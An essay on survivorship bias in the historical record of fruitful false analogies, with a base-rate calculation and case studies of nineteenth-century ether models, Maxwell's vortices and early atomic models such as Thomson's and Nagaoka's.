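# Survivorship bias in the historical record of fruitful false analogies

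## Famous successes and missing failures

A scientific analogy applies features of a familiar system to one that people understand less well. Some of the most celebrated analogies were wrong. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell pictured space as full of tiny spinning vortices when he reached the core of his theory of electromagnetism. The physicist Niels Bohr accounted for the light that hydrogen gives off by assuming that the electron circles the nucleus as a planet circles the sun. Physicists have since dropped both pictures but kept much of what came out of them.

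Defenders of speculative analogies often argue that Maxwell and Bohr reached true results by reasoning from false pictures, so an analogy that looks doubtful today also deserves some tolerance. This argument appeals most in young fields that cannot yet test many of their ideas, such as AI safety research.

Maxwell's vortices and Bohr's orbits are famous because they led to something. An analogy that somebody pursued for years without result rarely gets into a textbook, so a reader who knows ten textbook successes cannot tell whether they came from twenty analogies or ten thousand. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed a filter, in this case the analogies that are remembered.

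### What makes an analogy false, and what makes it fruitful

Philosophers call the familiar system in an analogy the source and the less understood one the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument that starts from known similarities between source and target, adds a further feature of the source, and concludes that the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion does not follow with certainty, and nobody has yet formulated an acceptable rule for telling good inferences of this form from bad ones. In an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical laws as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so.

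Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, gave the standard account of an analogy's parts in the 1960s, using terms that John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921. Her example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* presents it, is the comparison of a gas to a crowd of billiard balls:

- The positive analogy consists of what the two share. Molecules and billiard balls both have mass.
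- The negative analogy consists of what they do not share. Billiard balls have colours and molecules have none.
- The neutral analogy consists of the features that nobody has yet been able to assign to either side. An example is whether molecules present the same cross-section as billiard balls when they scatter off one another.

The neutral part of an analogy is the useful one for research, because every item in it is a testable question. Maxwell treated the gas comparison this way in 1860. He proposed to work out the laws of motion for an indefinite number of small, hard, perfectly elastic spheres that act on each other only when they collide, and then to compare the results with the behaviour of real gases. If the two agreed, he would have established "an important physical analogy". He also allowed that experiments on gases might contradict it.

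Any two systems differ somewhere, so every analogy has a negative part, and that alone does not make it false. Nobody who modelled a gas as a collection of billiard balls relied on the balls' colour. Here, a *false analogy* is one whose picture of the target is wrong in respects that its author relied on. People often discover the error late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Hesse's terms to describe Bohr's atom, whose early success showed real positive analogies with hydrogen, but whose neutral analogies proved negative once physicists applied the model to atoms with more than one electron.

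A *fruitful analogy* is one that led to a result, a method or a research question that lasted after scientists had dropped or corrected the analogy itself. A *sterile analogy* is one that somebody pursued and that led to nothing lasting. The definition requires pursuit because anyone can easily invent many comparisons, Achinstein's swans included, and the fruitful share of all conceivable comparisons would be close to zero and of no interest.

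Some cases are hard to classify. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are vortex rings in the ether, a fluid that physicists then believed filled space. The theory required the rings to be stable, and by 1887 Kelvin knew they were not. Molinari's *Disanalogies as a failure of De-idealization* describes the theory as now completely abandoned and largely forgotten, except that it anticipated developments in knot theory and considerably advanced the study of vortices in fluids. It was fruitful by the definition above, although it failed as an account of matter, the one thing Kelvin wanted from it. A stricter judge would call it a failure, and any count of successes depends on many such decisions.

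### The paintings of the saved

The oldest well-known statement of survivorship bias comes from Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods*. Diagoras of Melos, a Greek poet of the fifth century BC whom later writers called the Atheist, was visiting the island of Samothrace when a friend showed him pictures of people who had survived dangerous storms, as proof that the gods look after human beings. Diagoras asked where the pictures were of those who had drowned.

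Francis Bacon retold the story in his *Novum Organum* of 1620 with a small change, pointed out in the James Lind Library's notes to the passage. Bacon specified the people who drowned after calling on the gods. Cicero presumably meant this too, but making it explicit is useful because a test of prayer needs the sailors who prayed, both those who lived and those who died, rather than a count of all who drowned. The matching group for analogies is everyone who pursued one, whatever came of it. This group is called a *reference class*, and the share of it that proved fruitful is the *base rate*.

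Bacon thought the same error lay behind astrology and the reading of dreams, where people notice the predictions that come true and overlook the far more common failures. He added that it creeps into philosophy and the sciences "persistently and most subtly".

Failures in science go missing both from the stories of famous scientists and from history as a whole, when the people who failed are forgotten. The Ronin Institute's *Paul Graham on Risk and Discovery* discusses the essayist Paul Graham's remark that Isaac Newton "made three bets", on physics, alchemy and theology, at a time when they seemed about equally promising. Biographers understandably focus on physics, the one that worked, which gives readers the impression that Newton's judgment was unerring. The piece extends the point to people who worked on topics that looked as promising as physics but never had a breakthrough. Few people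 write biographies of them. Historians can find Newton's failures because archivists keep his writings, but an obscure contemporary's failures may have left no written record.

Philosophers filter the record further when they choose examples. Bolinska and Martin (2021) find in *The tragedy of the canon* that philosophers of science accumulated their standard stock of historical cases haphazardly. Some cases persist because they entered a debate early, and others because readers already know them. Prestigious scientists are over-represented, dramatic episodes displace ordinary work, and sometimes an author chooses a case because they like the story. The billiard-ball gas is one of their examples, since early work on scientific models relied overwhelmingly on a few simple physical ones. Bolinska and Martin do not measure how far the stock departs from a fair sample, and they discuss philosophy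 of science at large, of which analogies are a small part. But anyone looking for a historical case of a fruitful false analogy will mostly be choosing from this stock.

### How much a filter can do

A short calculation gives a sense of the size of the problem. Take a group of analogies that scientists pursued, and let *p* be the share that bore fruit. Let *a* be the probability that later generations remember a fruitful analogy, and *b* the probability that they remember a sterile one. Then a share *pa* of the whole group is both fruitful and remembered, and a share (1 − *p*)*b* is sterile and remembered. The fruitful share of the remembered cases is therefore

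*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose that *p* = 0.02, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.01. These values are invented but not outlandish. Out of 1,000 analogies, 20 are fruitful and 980 fail. Later generations remember 16 of the 20 and about 10 of the 980. Successes therefore make up about 62 per cent of the 26 or so remembered cases. A historian could study all 26 with perfect care and conclude that an analogy is more likely than not to be fruitful, even though 49 out of 50 fail.

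The calculation is easier to run backwards with odds than with percentages. The odds of success among remembered cases equal the odds in the whole group multiplied by *a*/*b*. In the example, the true odds are 1 to 49 and *a*/*b* is 80, so the remembered odds are 80 to 49. Only the ratio matters, so if people forgot nine tenths of both the successes and the failures, the 62 per cent would not change.

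Now suppose that someone has counted the remembered cases, found that 62 per cent were fruitful, and wants to know the base rate. The answer depends entirely on how much more memorable a success is than a failure:

| *a*/*b* (how many times likelier people are to remember a fruitful analogy) | Base rate implied by a remembered share of 62% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 80 | 2% |
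| 800 | 0.2% |

The same observation is consistent with a base rate of nearly two in three or one in five hundred. Nobody has measured *a*/*b* for scientific analogies in general, but there is some reason to expect it to be large, because the effects of successive filters multiply. A scientist decides what to publish, a historian decides what to write about, and an essayist decides what to cite. If each favours fruitful analogies by a little over four to one, which is not an extreme preference, the combined ratio is about 80.

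Defenders of analogy often present a list with no failures, which is the worst case for inference. When *b* is zero, the formula gives 100 per cent for every value of *p* above zero. The list would look the same whether all analogies were fruitful or only one in a million was and nobody recorded the rest.

Using a single *b* for all sterile analogies is a simplification, because people do remember some failures, usually those with a famous author or a good story. Molinari's example is the comparison of the grooves Schiaparelli observed on Mars to artificial canals. Notorious failures would be no fairer a sample than famous successes. The calculation also does not show that the base rate is low, since the first row of the table is as consistent with the 62 per cent as the last. Survivorship bias deprives the defender of evidence for a high rate, but a critic who asserts a low rate still has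 to find evidence for it elsewhere.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about Maxwell and Bohr tend to run together four different questions:

1. Possibility: can a false analogy be fruitful at all?
2. Frequency: how often are analogies fruitful?
3. Comparison: do analogies do better than other ways of finding ideas?
4. Causation: did the analogy bring about the success that people credit to it?

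The claim that nothing true can come out of a false picture is universal, so one sound counterexample refutes it. Bacon observed that a negative instance has more force than an affirmative one in testing a general axiom. Here his point favours the defenders of analogy, since Maxwell's vortices, if the case stands up, are the negative instance. A critic of speculative analogies should concede at once that a false analogy can lead to a true result.

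Collecting more successes does not show how often analogies succeed. Fifty remembered successes are a success rate of 50 per cent if there were also fifty failures, and about 1 per cent if there were five thousand. Finding a fifty-first success barely changes either figure. Joseph Priestley, the eighteenth-century chemist and writer on electricity, held that every discovery not due to mere accident had been made with the help of analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that he may have overstated the case. Even if he was right, his claim gives the share of discoveries that came from analogies, while a person deciding whether to pursue an analogy needs the share of analogies that lead to discoveries. If a hundred discoveries all came from analogies, and scientists had tried five thousand analogies to make them, Priestley's claim would be true and the base rate would be 2 per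 cent.

Estimating how often analogies prove fruitful requires a list compiled without regard to how they turned out. To guide a decision about whether to pursue an analogy, the rate should be calculated among all those that looked speculative at the time, because nobody knows at the outset which of them are false.

Cicero tells a second story about Diagoras that shows why comparison matters. Diagoras was at sea in a storm, and the frightened crew told him they deserved it for taking such a man aboard. He pointed to other ships in the same trouble and asked whether they thought he was aboard those too. Similarly, a success rate of two per cent for analogies is poor if one in ten ideas from systematic experiment bears fruit, but very good if only one in a thousand does.

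Comparing how often two sources of ideas succeed can be easier than estimating the success rate of either, because the bias toward remembering successes may cancel out. Suppose that 62 per cent of remembered analogies were fruitful, against 45 per cent of remembered ideas from some other source. The odds of being fruitful are then about 1.6 and 0.8, a ratio of two to one. If memory favours successes over failures by the same factor, *a*/*b*, for both sources, that ratio also holds among all attempts, including forgotten ones, whatever the factor is. This is a strong assumption. Spinning vortices and miniature solar systems make better stories than a long series of measurements, and if people remember fruitful analogies partly for their imagery, the comparison will overstate analogy's advantage.

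Causation has to be settled case by case. Bolinska and Martin hold that a historical episode can serve as evidence on a question only if its outcome was sensitive to the factor at issue. Their example is the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who reported in 1919 that eclipse observations supported Einstein's theory of gravity. Some historians believe that Eddington discarded part of his data because he wanted a reconciliation with German science after the war. If he would have announced the same result whatever the data, we can't use the episode to learn how scientists reason from evidence. Others have argued that he had good methodological reasons for discarding the data, and if they are right, the episode can serve as evidence.

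Famous cases can look quite different after this kind of inspection. Bolinska and Martin examine one in detail, though it involves prediction rather than analogy. In the usual story, Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered a French prize competition, announced in 1817, with a theory of light as a wave. A sceptical judge, Siméon Denis Poisson, derived from it the apparently absurd consequence that the shadow of a disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Another judge looked for the spot and found it, and the wave theory prevailed. The philosopher John Worrall went back to the sources and found that Fresnel had only one competitor, a mediocre one. In the prize citation, the judges avoided the question of what light is, and those who believed in particles of light went on believing in them for some time. The committee had been most impressed by Fresnel's treatment of a phenomenon already known, the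 diffraction of light at a straight edge. The bright spot seems to have had little to do with his winning the prize.

An analogy can get more credit than it deserves. A scientist may reach a result by mathematics or experiment and add the analogy afterwards to explain it, or may have been about to reach the result by another route. The fame of a success doesn't show which of these happened. If the analogy didn't contribute to the result, the case has no place in the argument, even as proof that a false analogy can be fruitful.

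### Trying an idea and believing it

*Heuristic use* of an analogy means letting it suggest hypotheses or experiments, while *evidential use* means treating it as a reason to believe something about the target.

A clear heuristic case comes from pharmacology. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, chemically similar to morphine, as remedies for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that the compound might share morphine's narcotic effects too. He used the analogy to decide what to test, but the evidence that meperidine was an effective painkiller came from tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people.

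The philosopher Thomas Reid, by contrast, argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because they resemble the Earth. They orbit the sun and get their light from it, they turn on their axes, and several have moons. Reid claimed only that the conclusion was "not unreasonable", but he had no experiment to test it, so any support had to come from the resemblance. Calling both men's conclusions "plausible" hides this difference, since the word can mean that an idea is worth investigating or that it has some probability of being true.

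Using an analogy as a heuristic can also mislead researchers. For many years in the nineteenth century, some physicists treated atoms as something like tuning forks and searched the elements' spectral lines for the frequency patterns of a harmonic oscillator. Quantum theory later explained the lines in an entirely different way. By suggesting where to look, the analogy had steered people away from looking elsewhere. The Stanford entry mentions a worse outcome, in which an unproductive analogy becomes entrenched and researchers start producing data that conform to it.

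Philosophers disagree about whether analogies can ever legitimately be used as evidence. Hesse argued that some can confirm a hypothesis in the Bayesian sense, meaning that they raise its probability. She called these material analogies, in which the two systems resemble each other in their concrete features and do not merely obey the same equations. Paul Bartha argues that the known resemblances are already part of the background knowledge used to assess the hypothesis, so pointing them out cannot raise its probability. On his view, an analogy can at most justify a starting probability that is not negligible. If Bartha is right, somebody still has to decide how large that starting probability should be, and it would be sensible to consider how often similar analogies have turned out true.

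A feeling that an analogy is sound is not enough. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993), reviewing research on how people interpret analogies, report that adults focus on relations and ignore attributes, and that they judge an analogy sounder when the two systems share a connected structure of relations. The solar-system model of the atom meets that standard very well. The nucleus attracts the electron as the sun attracts a planet, the lighter body orbits the heavier one, and people ignore the sun's heat and yellow color.

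If Maxwell's vortices and Bohr's orbits did contribute to what followed, they are examples of successful heuristic use of an analogy. They cannot be examples of successful evidential use, because anyone who took the analogy as grounds for believing in them ended up with a false belief.

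## Maxwell's vortices among nineteenth-century models of the ether

Light behaves like a wave, and nineteenth-century physicists assumed that a wave needs a medium, which for light they called the ether. According to The Victorian Web, an online reference work on the period, the ether had to be thin enough not to slow the planets and rigid enough to carry light. It had to be rigid because light vibrates at right angles to its path, and among familiar materials only solids carry such vibrations through their interior. Between the 1820s and the 1890s, physicists tried to meet both demands by comparing the ether to elastic solids, jelly, flywheels and turbulent water. Maxwell's vortices were one of these attempts. The rival models are easier to recover than most failed analogies because eminent people devised and published them.

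### Vortices and idle wheels

Maxwell published his model in a four-part paper, "On Physical Lines of Force", in 1861 and 1862. Michael Faraday had pictured magnets and currents as surrounded by lines of force, and Maxwell wanted a medium whose motions would account for them. Faraday had also discovered that a magnetic field rotates the plane in which light vibrates, which suggested that something in the field was spinning. Maxwell filled space with tiny elastic cells, each rotating about an axis along the line of force. A spinning elastic body bulges at its equator and shrinks along its axis, so the cells pulled along the lines and pushed sideways, as the known magnetic forces required.

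Neighbouring wheels that turn in the same direction rub where they touch, so engineers put a small idle wheel between them. Maxwell likewise put a layer of small particles between the cells. In a conductor the particles can move from cell to cell, and their flow is the electric current. In an insulator they cannot leave, so a push on them only distorts the cells. The particles carry no charge, and Chalmers (2001), in *Maxwell, Mechanism, and the Nature of Electricity*, warns against thinking of them as electrons. A charged body in this model has a surplus of particles at its surface, and the distorted cells around it produce the attraction and repulsion.

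While the cells of an insulator are yielding, the particles shift slightly, and Maxwell counted that brief shift as a current too. This is the *displacement current*. In modern notation, Ampère's law relates a magnetic field **B** to the density of electric current **J** by curl **B** = μ₀**J**, where the curl measures how strongly a field circulates around a point and μ₀ is a constant. Maxwell's change amounts to

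curl **B** = μ₀**J** + μ₀ε₀ ∂**E**/∂*t*

where **E** is the electric field and ε₀ another constant. The new term means that a changing electric field produces a magnetic field even where no charge flows. Faraday had already found that a changing magnetic field produces an electric one, so the two can sustain each other as a wave. Physicists still use the equation.

An elastic medium carries transverse waves at a speed equal to the square root of the ratio of its rigidity to its density. Maxwell expressed both in electrical terms, and the speed came out equal to the ratio between two units of charge, one based on the force between charges at rest and the other on the magnetic force between currents. Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had measured this ratio in 1856, and Maxwell used their figure to calculate a speed of 310,740 kilometres per second. Hippolyte Fizeau's value for the speed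 of light was 314,858, just over 1 per cent higher. Maxwell wrote that "we can scarcely avoid the inference" that light consists of waves in the medium that causes electricity and magnetism.

### The rival ethers

An elastic solid was the obvious model for the ether. In the 1830s Augustin-Louis Cauchy in France and George Green in England tried to derive optics from the theory of how solids deform. But a solid also carries waves of compression, and nobody had observed any in light. Green dealt with them by assuming that the ether was practically incompressible, and Cauchy at one point assumed that their speed was zero. Even then, the theory needed special assumptions to reproduce the observed brightness of reflected light. Optics kept nothing that depended on the solid, but other fields still use some of the mathematics. Green's formula for the energy of a strained solid, which he devised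 for the ether, is still basic to elasticity theory, and seismologists use a solution for spreading waves that George Gabriel Stokes worked out in 1849 for light.

Stokes's own ether, from the 1840s, was more like jelly or pitch. Pitch shatters under a hammer but flows if left for weeks, and Stokes suggested that the ether might likewise behave as a solid for the rapid vibrations of light and a liquid for a slowly moving planet. He supposed that the Earth drags the nearby ether along, so that instruments on the ground should detect no ether wind. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the wind in 1887 and failed to find it, as Stokes would have expected. But Hendrik Lorentz had shown in 1886 that the flow Stokes needed was impossible. The apparent positions of the stars required the ether to move without eddies, and an incompressible ether moving that way could not stick to the Earth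 over its whole surface. Relativity later explained the missing wind without an ether.

James MacCullagh of Dublin worked backwards from the phenomena. In 1839 he found an energy formula that yielded the main laws of reflection, refraction and double refraction (the splitting of light by crystals). He borrowed the general mathematics of mechanics, but the material that the formula described was unlike any known solid. An ordinary solid resists compression and shear and turns freely as a whole. MacCullagh's ether resisted only rotation. If **e** is the displacement of a piece of ether, ρ its density and *k* its resistance to rotation, the equation of motion is

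ρ ∂²**e**/∂*t*² = −*k* curl curl **e**

Stokes objected in 1862 that such a medium would resist rotation relative to absolute space, which would violate conservation of angular momentum.

In 1879 George Francis FitzGerald, also of Dublin, translated MacCullagh's theory into Maxwell's. He took the ether's velocity, ∂**e**/∂*t*, to represent the magnetic field and its rotation, curl **e**, to represent the electric displacement. MacCullagh's equation of motion then becomes Faraday's law of induction. Ampère's law for empty space, with Maxwell's extra term, follows because the curl of the velocity is the rate of change of the rotation. As Chalmers explains, FitzGerald could now treat reflection, refraction and double refraction electromagnetically, which Maxwell had not managed, although the translation did not remove the mechanical fault.

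Kelvin tackled the fault around 1889. A gyrostat, a spinning flywheel in a case, resists tilting of its axis, so a framework of gyrostats can resist rotation as MacCullagh's ether did. Ariew and Barker (1986) point out in *Duhem on Maxwell* that Kelvin meant this only to show that MacCullagh's ether was consistent with Newtonian mechanics. He did not suppose that space contains flywheels, and the model predicted nothing new.

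FitzGerald was equally modest about the model he built in 1885, a board of wheels connected by rubber bands. When neighbouring wheels turn at different speeds, one side of the band between them stretches and the other slackens. The spinning represented magnetism, and the strain in the bands represented electric displacement. The model reproduced equations he already had, and the Victorian Web describes it as an illustration that FitzGerald did not intend as an explanation of physical reality.

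Kelvin and FitzGerald also tried to model the ether without solid parts, as a "vortex sponge", a frictionless liquid full of small whirls pointing in every direction. Kelvin calculated in 1887 that the turbulence could make the liquid stiff enough to carry sideways waves, but neither man could show that the whirls would stay in place. The vortex-sponge ether came to nothing, but Kelvin's calculation became an early contribution to the theory of turbulence. His vortex atom, too, came to nothing in physics but was useful to mathematics.

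The Norwegian mathematician Carl Anton Bjerknes compared electric and magnetic bodies to balls pulsating in water. Two balls that swell and shrink in step attract each other with a force that falls off as the square of the distance, and balls out of step repel. He demonstrated both effects at the Paris electrical exhibition of 1881. The law had the right form but the wrong sign, since like charges repel. Physicists dropped the analogy, but acoustics researchers still call the force between bubbles in a sound field the Bjerknes force. In the 1890s, while trying to extend these results to fluids of varying density, his son Vilhelm derived a theorem about circulation that became one of the foundations of scientific weather forecasting.

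Karl Pearson, who later became famous as a statistician, proposed in 1891 that an atom is a point where ether squirts into space, perhaps from a fourth dimension. Two such jets in an incompressible fluid attract each other by an inverse-square law, and Pearson hoped this would explain gravitation. The theory also allowed for "negative matter", points where ether drains out of space, which would be repelled by ordinary matter. Nobody has found negative matter, and later physics did not build on Pearson's theory.

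### How many of them were fruitful?

| Model | Borrowed from | Lasting result about light or electricity | Lasting result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic solid, 1830s | Ordinary solids | None | Elasticity theory, earthquake waves |
| MacCullagh's ether, 1839 | General mechanics | Equations for light | None |
| Stokes's ether, 1840s | Jelly and pitch | Arguable: helped to pose the question of an ether wind | None |
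| Maxwell's vortices, 1861–62 | Spinning cells, idle wheels | Displacement current, light as an electromagnetic wave | None |
| Bjerknes's spheres, shown 1881 | Pulsating balls in water | None | Force between bubbles, circulation theorem |
| FitzGerald's model, 1885 | Wheels and rubber bands | None | None |
| Vortex sponge, 1880s | Turbulent liquid | None | Early turbulence theory |
| Kelvin's gyrostatic ether, 1889 | Flywheels | None | Arguable: proof that mechanics permits a medium like MacCullagh's |
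| Pearson's squirts, 1891 | Jets of fluid | None | None |

The success rate of the nine ether models depends on what counts as fruitful. None described a real mechanism. Two, MacCullagh's and Maxwell's, left equations or results about light and electricity, which the ether was supposed to explain. Five left something lasting in some field, or seven if the two arguable cases are included. The rate can therefore be 0, 22, 56 or 78 per cent.

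Whether MacCullagh's model counts as fruitful depends on the criterion and the date. A fair judge in 1870 would have called it sterile, because Stokes had discredited the mechanism and nobody had found another use for the equations. After 1879 the same judge would have had to reverse that verdict. A stricter judge might still say that the mechanical analogy had little to do with the equations' success, since MacCullagh chose his energy formula to fit optical laws he already knew.

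The list of nine is also incomplete. It covers the ethers that still have a name attached, most of which came from physicists famous for other work. The entry for elastic solids combines several theories, more than one of them by Cauchy, and counting each separately would lower the rate. Maxwell remarked in his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873) that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given connection between motions. With so few cases, changing one verdict moves the result by 11 percentage points.

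### Did the vortices lead to the displacement current?

Historians disagree about whether Maxwell's model deserves its place among the successes. Daniel Siegel thinks it does. In *The elaboration of the molecular-vortex model* (1992), he argues that Maxwell intended the model as a serious account of reality and that it was central to his thinking about electromagnetism. In the book's next chapter, *The introduction of the displacement current* (1992), he writes that Maxwell changed Ampère's law with the immediate aim of extending the vortex theory to static electricity. Maxwell presented the new term as the result of a mechanical calculation of how the idle wheels flow as the cells deform. Chalmers replies that Maxwell succeeded despite his attempt to reduce electricity to mechanics. He thinks Maxwell took the decisive step for electrical reasons, and that the model produced only a hint of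 the later theory of light.

Nappo (2021), in *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies*, reconstructs both mechanical and electrical reasons for making the cells elastic. Mechanically, the particles could roll against the cells without losing energy only if the cells were elastic. Electrically, the model so far covered magnets, currents and induction but not static charge, and an insulator recovers from electrical stress much as a spring recovers from being stretched. Maxwell took from Faraday and Ottaviano Mossotti the idea that electricity shifts slightly within each molecule of an insulator. Chalmers points out that Maxwell called this idea independent of any theory about the insulator's internal mechanism, and that he used almost the same words in 1864, after he had abandoned the model. Heimann (1970), in *Maxwell and the modes of consistent representation*, likewise traces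 the picture of polarised particles from the 1861–62 paper to the *Treatise*. Chalmers therefore has the better case on the origin of displacement.

Siegel's case is stronger for the change to Ampère's law. The old law implies that charge never builds up anywhere, which is false while a body is charging. Nappo discusses an observation by the physicist Harold Zapolski that fixing this, so that charge is conserved, requires only part of Maxwell's new term, the part due to the electric field that spreads out from charges. Maxwell also included the part due to the circulating field, without which there are no light waves. His model produced both parts together, because its cells yield to any electric force. Chalmers answers this too, arguing from the work of the historian Joan Bromberg that the displacement current of 1862 did not yet produce a magnetic field in the way that electromagnetic waves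 need, and that Maxwell had to rework it before he had a theory of light.

The wave speed depended most on the mechanics, since calculating the speed of elastic waves requires a medium with rigidity and density. It was also less secure than its near-perfect agreement with the speed of light suggests. The result depended on the shape and elasticity of the cells, and Chalmers estimates that the model fixed the speed only to within a factor of about two. Siegel has shown that Maxwell chose details he expected to give a simple answer. Maxwell also made an error of a factor of √2, and correcting it gives about 220,000 kilometres per second, far too slow for light. Maxwell wrote that he had worked out the formulae in the country "before seeing Weber's number", the measured ratio of the units. If so, he did not adjust the model to reach a number he already knew, and Siegel believes him.

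Maxwell told Faraday that the coincidence revealed by this calculation gave strong reason to think that light and electromagnetism share a medium, "whether my theory is a fact or not". Nancy Nersessian, a philosopher of science, doubts that he committed himself to this inference in the published paper, while Siegel takes it as support for a physical hypothesis. Nappo argues that Maxwell treated the analogy as evidence. If so, using a false analogy as evidence led him to a true belief about light, though with considerable luck, as the missing √2 shows.

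Other physicists were also close to connecting light with electromagnetism. In 1857 Gustav Kirchhoff calculated, from a theory of forces acting at a distance, that an electrical disturbance in a wire of negligible resistance travels at nearly the speed of light. Ludvig Lorenz published an electrical theory of light in 1867 without any mechanical model of the ether. The vortices probably explain why Maxwell calculated the speed of a wave in 1861, and to that extent they contributed to his discovery, but physicists would very likely have found the connection without them.

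Maxwell's followers provide another test. In 1881 Richard Glazebrook added a term to the energy of the ether that connected three known effects of magnetism: Faraday's rotation of light, John Kerr's discovery that a magnet alters the light it reflects, and Edwin Hall's discovery of a sideways voltage in a current-carrying conductor. Chalmers found no mechanical reasoning behind any of the three discoveries, though Glazebrook's later treatment makes it look as if mechanics could have predicted any one of them from another. Faraday looked for an effect of electricity on light in 1822, 1833 and 1845 before he thought of using a magnet. Kerr reasoned from known facts about iron and reflection. Hall was puzzled by a statement in Maxwell's *Treatise* that a magnet acts on the conductor and not on the current in it, and his experiment in effect refuted Maxwell's account.

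### Duhem's complaint

The French physicist Pierre Duhem thought that models were routinely credited with discoveries they had not produced. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, first published as a book in French in 1906, he argued in a chapter on mechanical models that the common belief that they lead to discoveries is largely an illusion. Someone reaches a theory by experiment or abstract reasoning, and a model of it is built afterwards. People gradually remember the model and forget the theory, until readers who don't look into the history assume that the model led to the discovery. Duhem compared such models to parasitic plants clinging to a tree that was already strong.

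One of Duhem's examples was osmotic pressure. Willard Gibbs and J. H. van 't Hoff had worked from thermodynamics and François-Marie Raoult from experiments, and the theory was mature before anyone added pictures of moving molecules. Duhem could not find any discovery of Kelvin's that a mechanical model had suggested. He also thought the vortices had not helped Maxwell at all. In his view, the derivation showed that Maxwell knew the results in advance, and he had falsified a formula of elasticity to get them.

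Duhem accepted that models had sometimes led to discoveries, so Suárez goes too far in *The Ample Modelling Mind* in saying that Duhem denied them even a minor role in suggesting better theories. Duhem said it would be ridiculous to claim that no model had ever led to a discovery, and he remarked that even astrology had played a part in the development of celestial mechanics. He granted that Lorentz's theory of light, which rested on mechanical hypotheses, had prompted Pieter Zeeman to look for the splitting of spectral lines in a magnetic field. But he concluded that models had contributed little compared with abstract theory.

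This complaint is closely related to survivorship bias. Duhem was mostly concerned with successes that people credit to the wrong cause, and he did not list failed models or count failed abstract theories. Like Priestley with analogies, he looked at the share of discoveries that came from models, which does not show how often models succeed.

Duhem was a biased judge of Maxwell. He wanted physics to develop continuously from its past, and Ariew and Barker trace his hostility to Maxwell to that principle. He preferred Hermann von Helmholtz's electrical theory because it grew out of the work of Ampère and his successors. Duhem's 1902 book on Maxwell accused him of "incredible rashness". When Duhem sent Pierre Curie the book, Curie replied that it would be good if French physicists showed some of that rashness.

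There are also good reasons to think Duhem undercounted fruitful analogies. He dismissed Johannes van der Waals's molecular theory of liquids and gases because he thought its equation too simple and its law of corresponding states, which relates the behaviour of different substances, too crude. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes used that law to plan the liquefaction of helium, which he achieved in 1908. Duhem discounted Zeeman's discovery partly because it showed that Lorentz's theory needed major changes, but an analogy can be fruitful and still need correcting. Even Chalmers, who largely shares Duhem's view of Maxwell's vortices, warns against generalising from them, because Maxwell's other great achievement was a successful mechanical theory of heat, built on colliding molecules.

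The largest omission comes from Duhem's definitions. He distinguished models from analogies between two groups of phenomena, and he called the search for such analogies perhaps the surest and most fruitful method of constructing physical theories. He therefore did not credit models with the successes of Georg Ohm, who applied Joseph Fourier's equations for heat to electricity, or Christiaan Huygens, who took the idea of a light wave from sound. But Huygens wrongly pictured light as a series of pushes through the ether in the direction of travel, as in sound, so his analogy belongs in a count of fruitful false analogies.

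## Bohr's atom among the atomic models of 1897 to 1913

J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron in 1897 showed that atoms contained light particles with negative charge. They also had to contain positive charge, but nobody knew where it was. Over the next sixteen years physicists proposed at least a dozen arrangements. Niels Bohr published the last in 1913, and it displaced the others almost completely. In *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, his edition of Bohr's papers, the historian Kragh (2022) writes that about ten years later physicists generally regarded atomic theory without Bohr's atom as nonsense.

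The models had several things to explain. Atoms are stable, yet by the laws of electromagnetism a circling electron should radiate its energy away and fall inward. The elements repeat their chemical properties in the pattern of the periodic table. Each element also gives off light only at particular frequencies. In 1885 Johann Balmer had found a formula for hydrogen's visible lines, which in terms of the frequency ν reads

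ν = *R*(1/2² − 1/*n*²), with *n* = 3, 4, 5 and so on.

The number *R*, now named after Johannes Rydberg, came from measurement, and nobody could say why it had the value it did.

### The competitors

Thomson's own atom was the leading model of the period. Baily (2012), in *Early Atomic Models*, traces his atom-building back to the 1880s, when he worked on vortex atoms like Kelvin's. In his 1904 model, electrons circulate in rings inside a sphere of uniform positive charge. Thomson had in mind an experiment by Alfred Mayer, in which magnetised needles floating on corks settle into rings. The pull toward the centre of the positive sphere grows with distance, so a ring of electrons can be stable if it turns fast enough. Adding electrons changed the rings in a way that resembled the periodic table. Thomson also proposed that radioactivity occurs when the electrons gradually slow down until the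 ring bursts. He could not derive Balmer's formula, but his calculations of how atoms scatter radiation suggested that the number of electrons is about half the atomic weight. Heilbron (2013), in *The Mind that Created the Bohr Atom*, says Ernest Rutherford's work then confirmed this.

Jean Perrin suggested in 1901 that electrons circle a positively charged center as planets circle the sun. In his 1926 Nobel lecture, quoted in Skulls in the Stars' *Who first suggested the nuclear atom?* (2009), he claimed to have been the first to suggest this, but admitted that he "never tried or even saw any means of verifying this conception".

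Hantaro Nagaoka, in Japan, modelled the atom on Saturn. Maxwell had shown in 1859 that Saturn's rings must consist of many small bodies, and that a slight disturbance makes such a ring oscillate without destroying it. In 1904 Nagaoka replaced the small bodies with electrons and the planet with a positive centre. The oscillations gave him something like the observed spectra, and even a splitting of the lines in a magnetic field. But he had relied on a stability that requires the bodies in the ring to attract one another, and electrons repel. Heilbron points out that Saturn's rings would not be stable either if their particles repelled.

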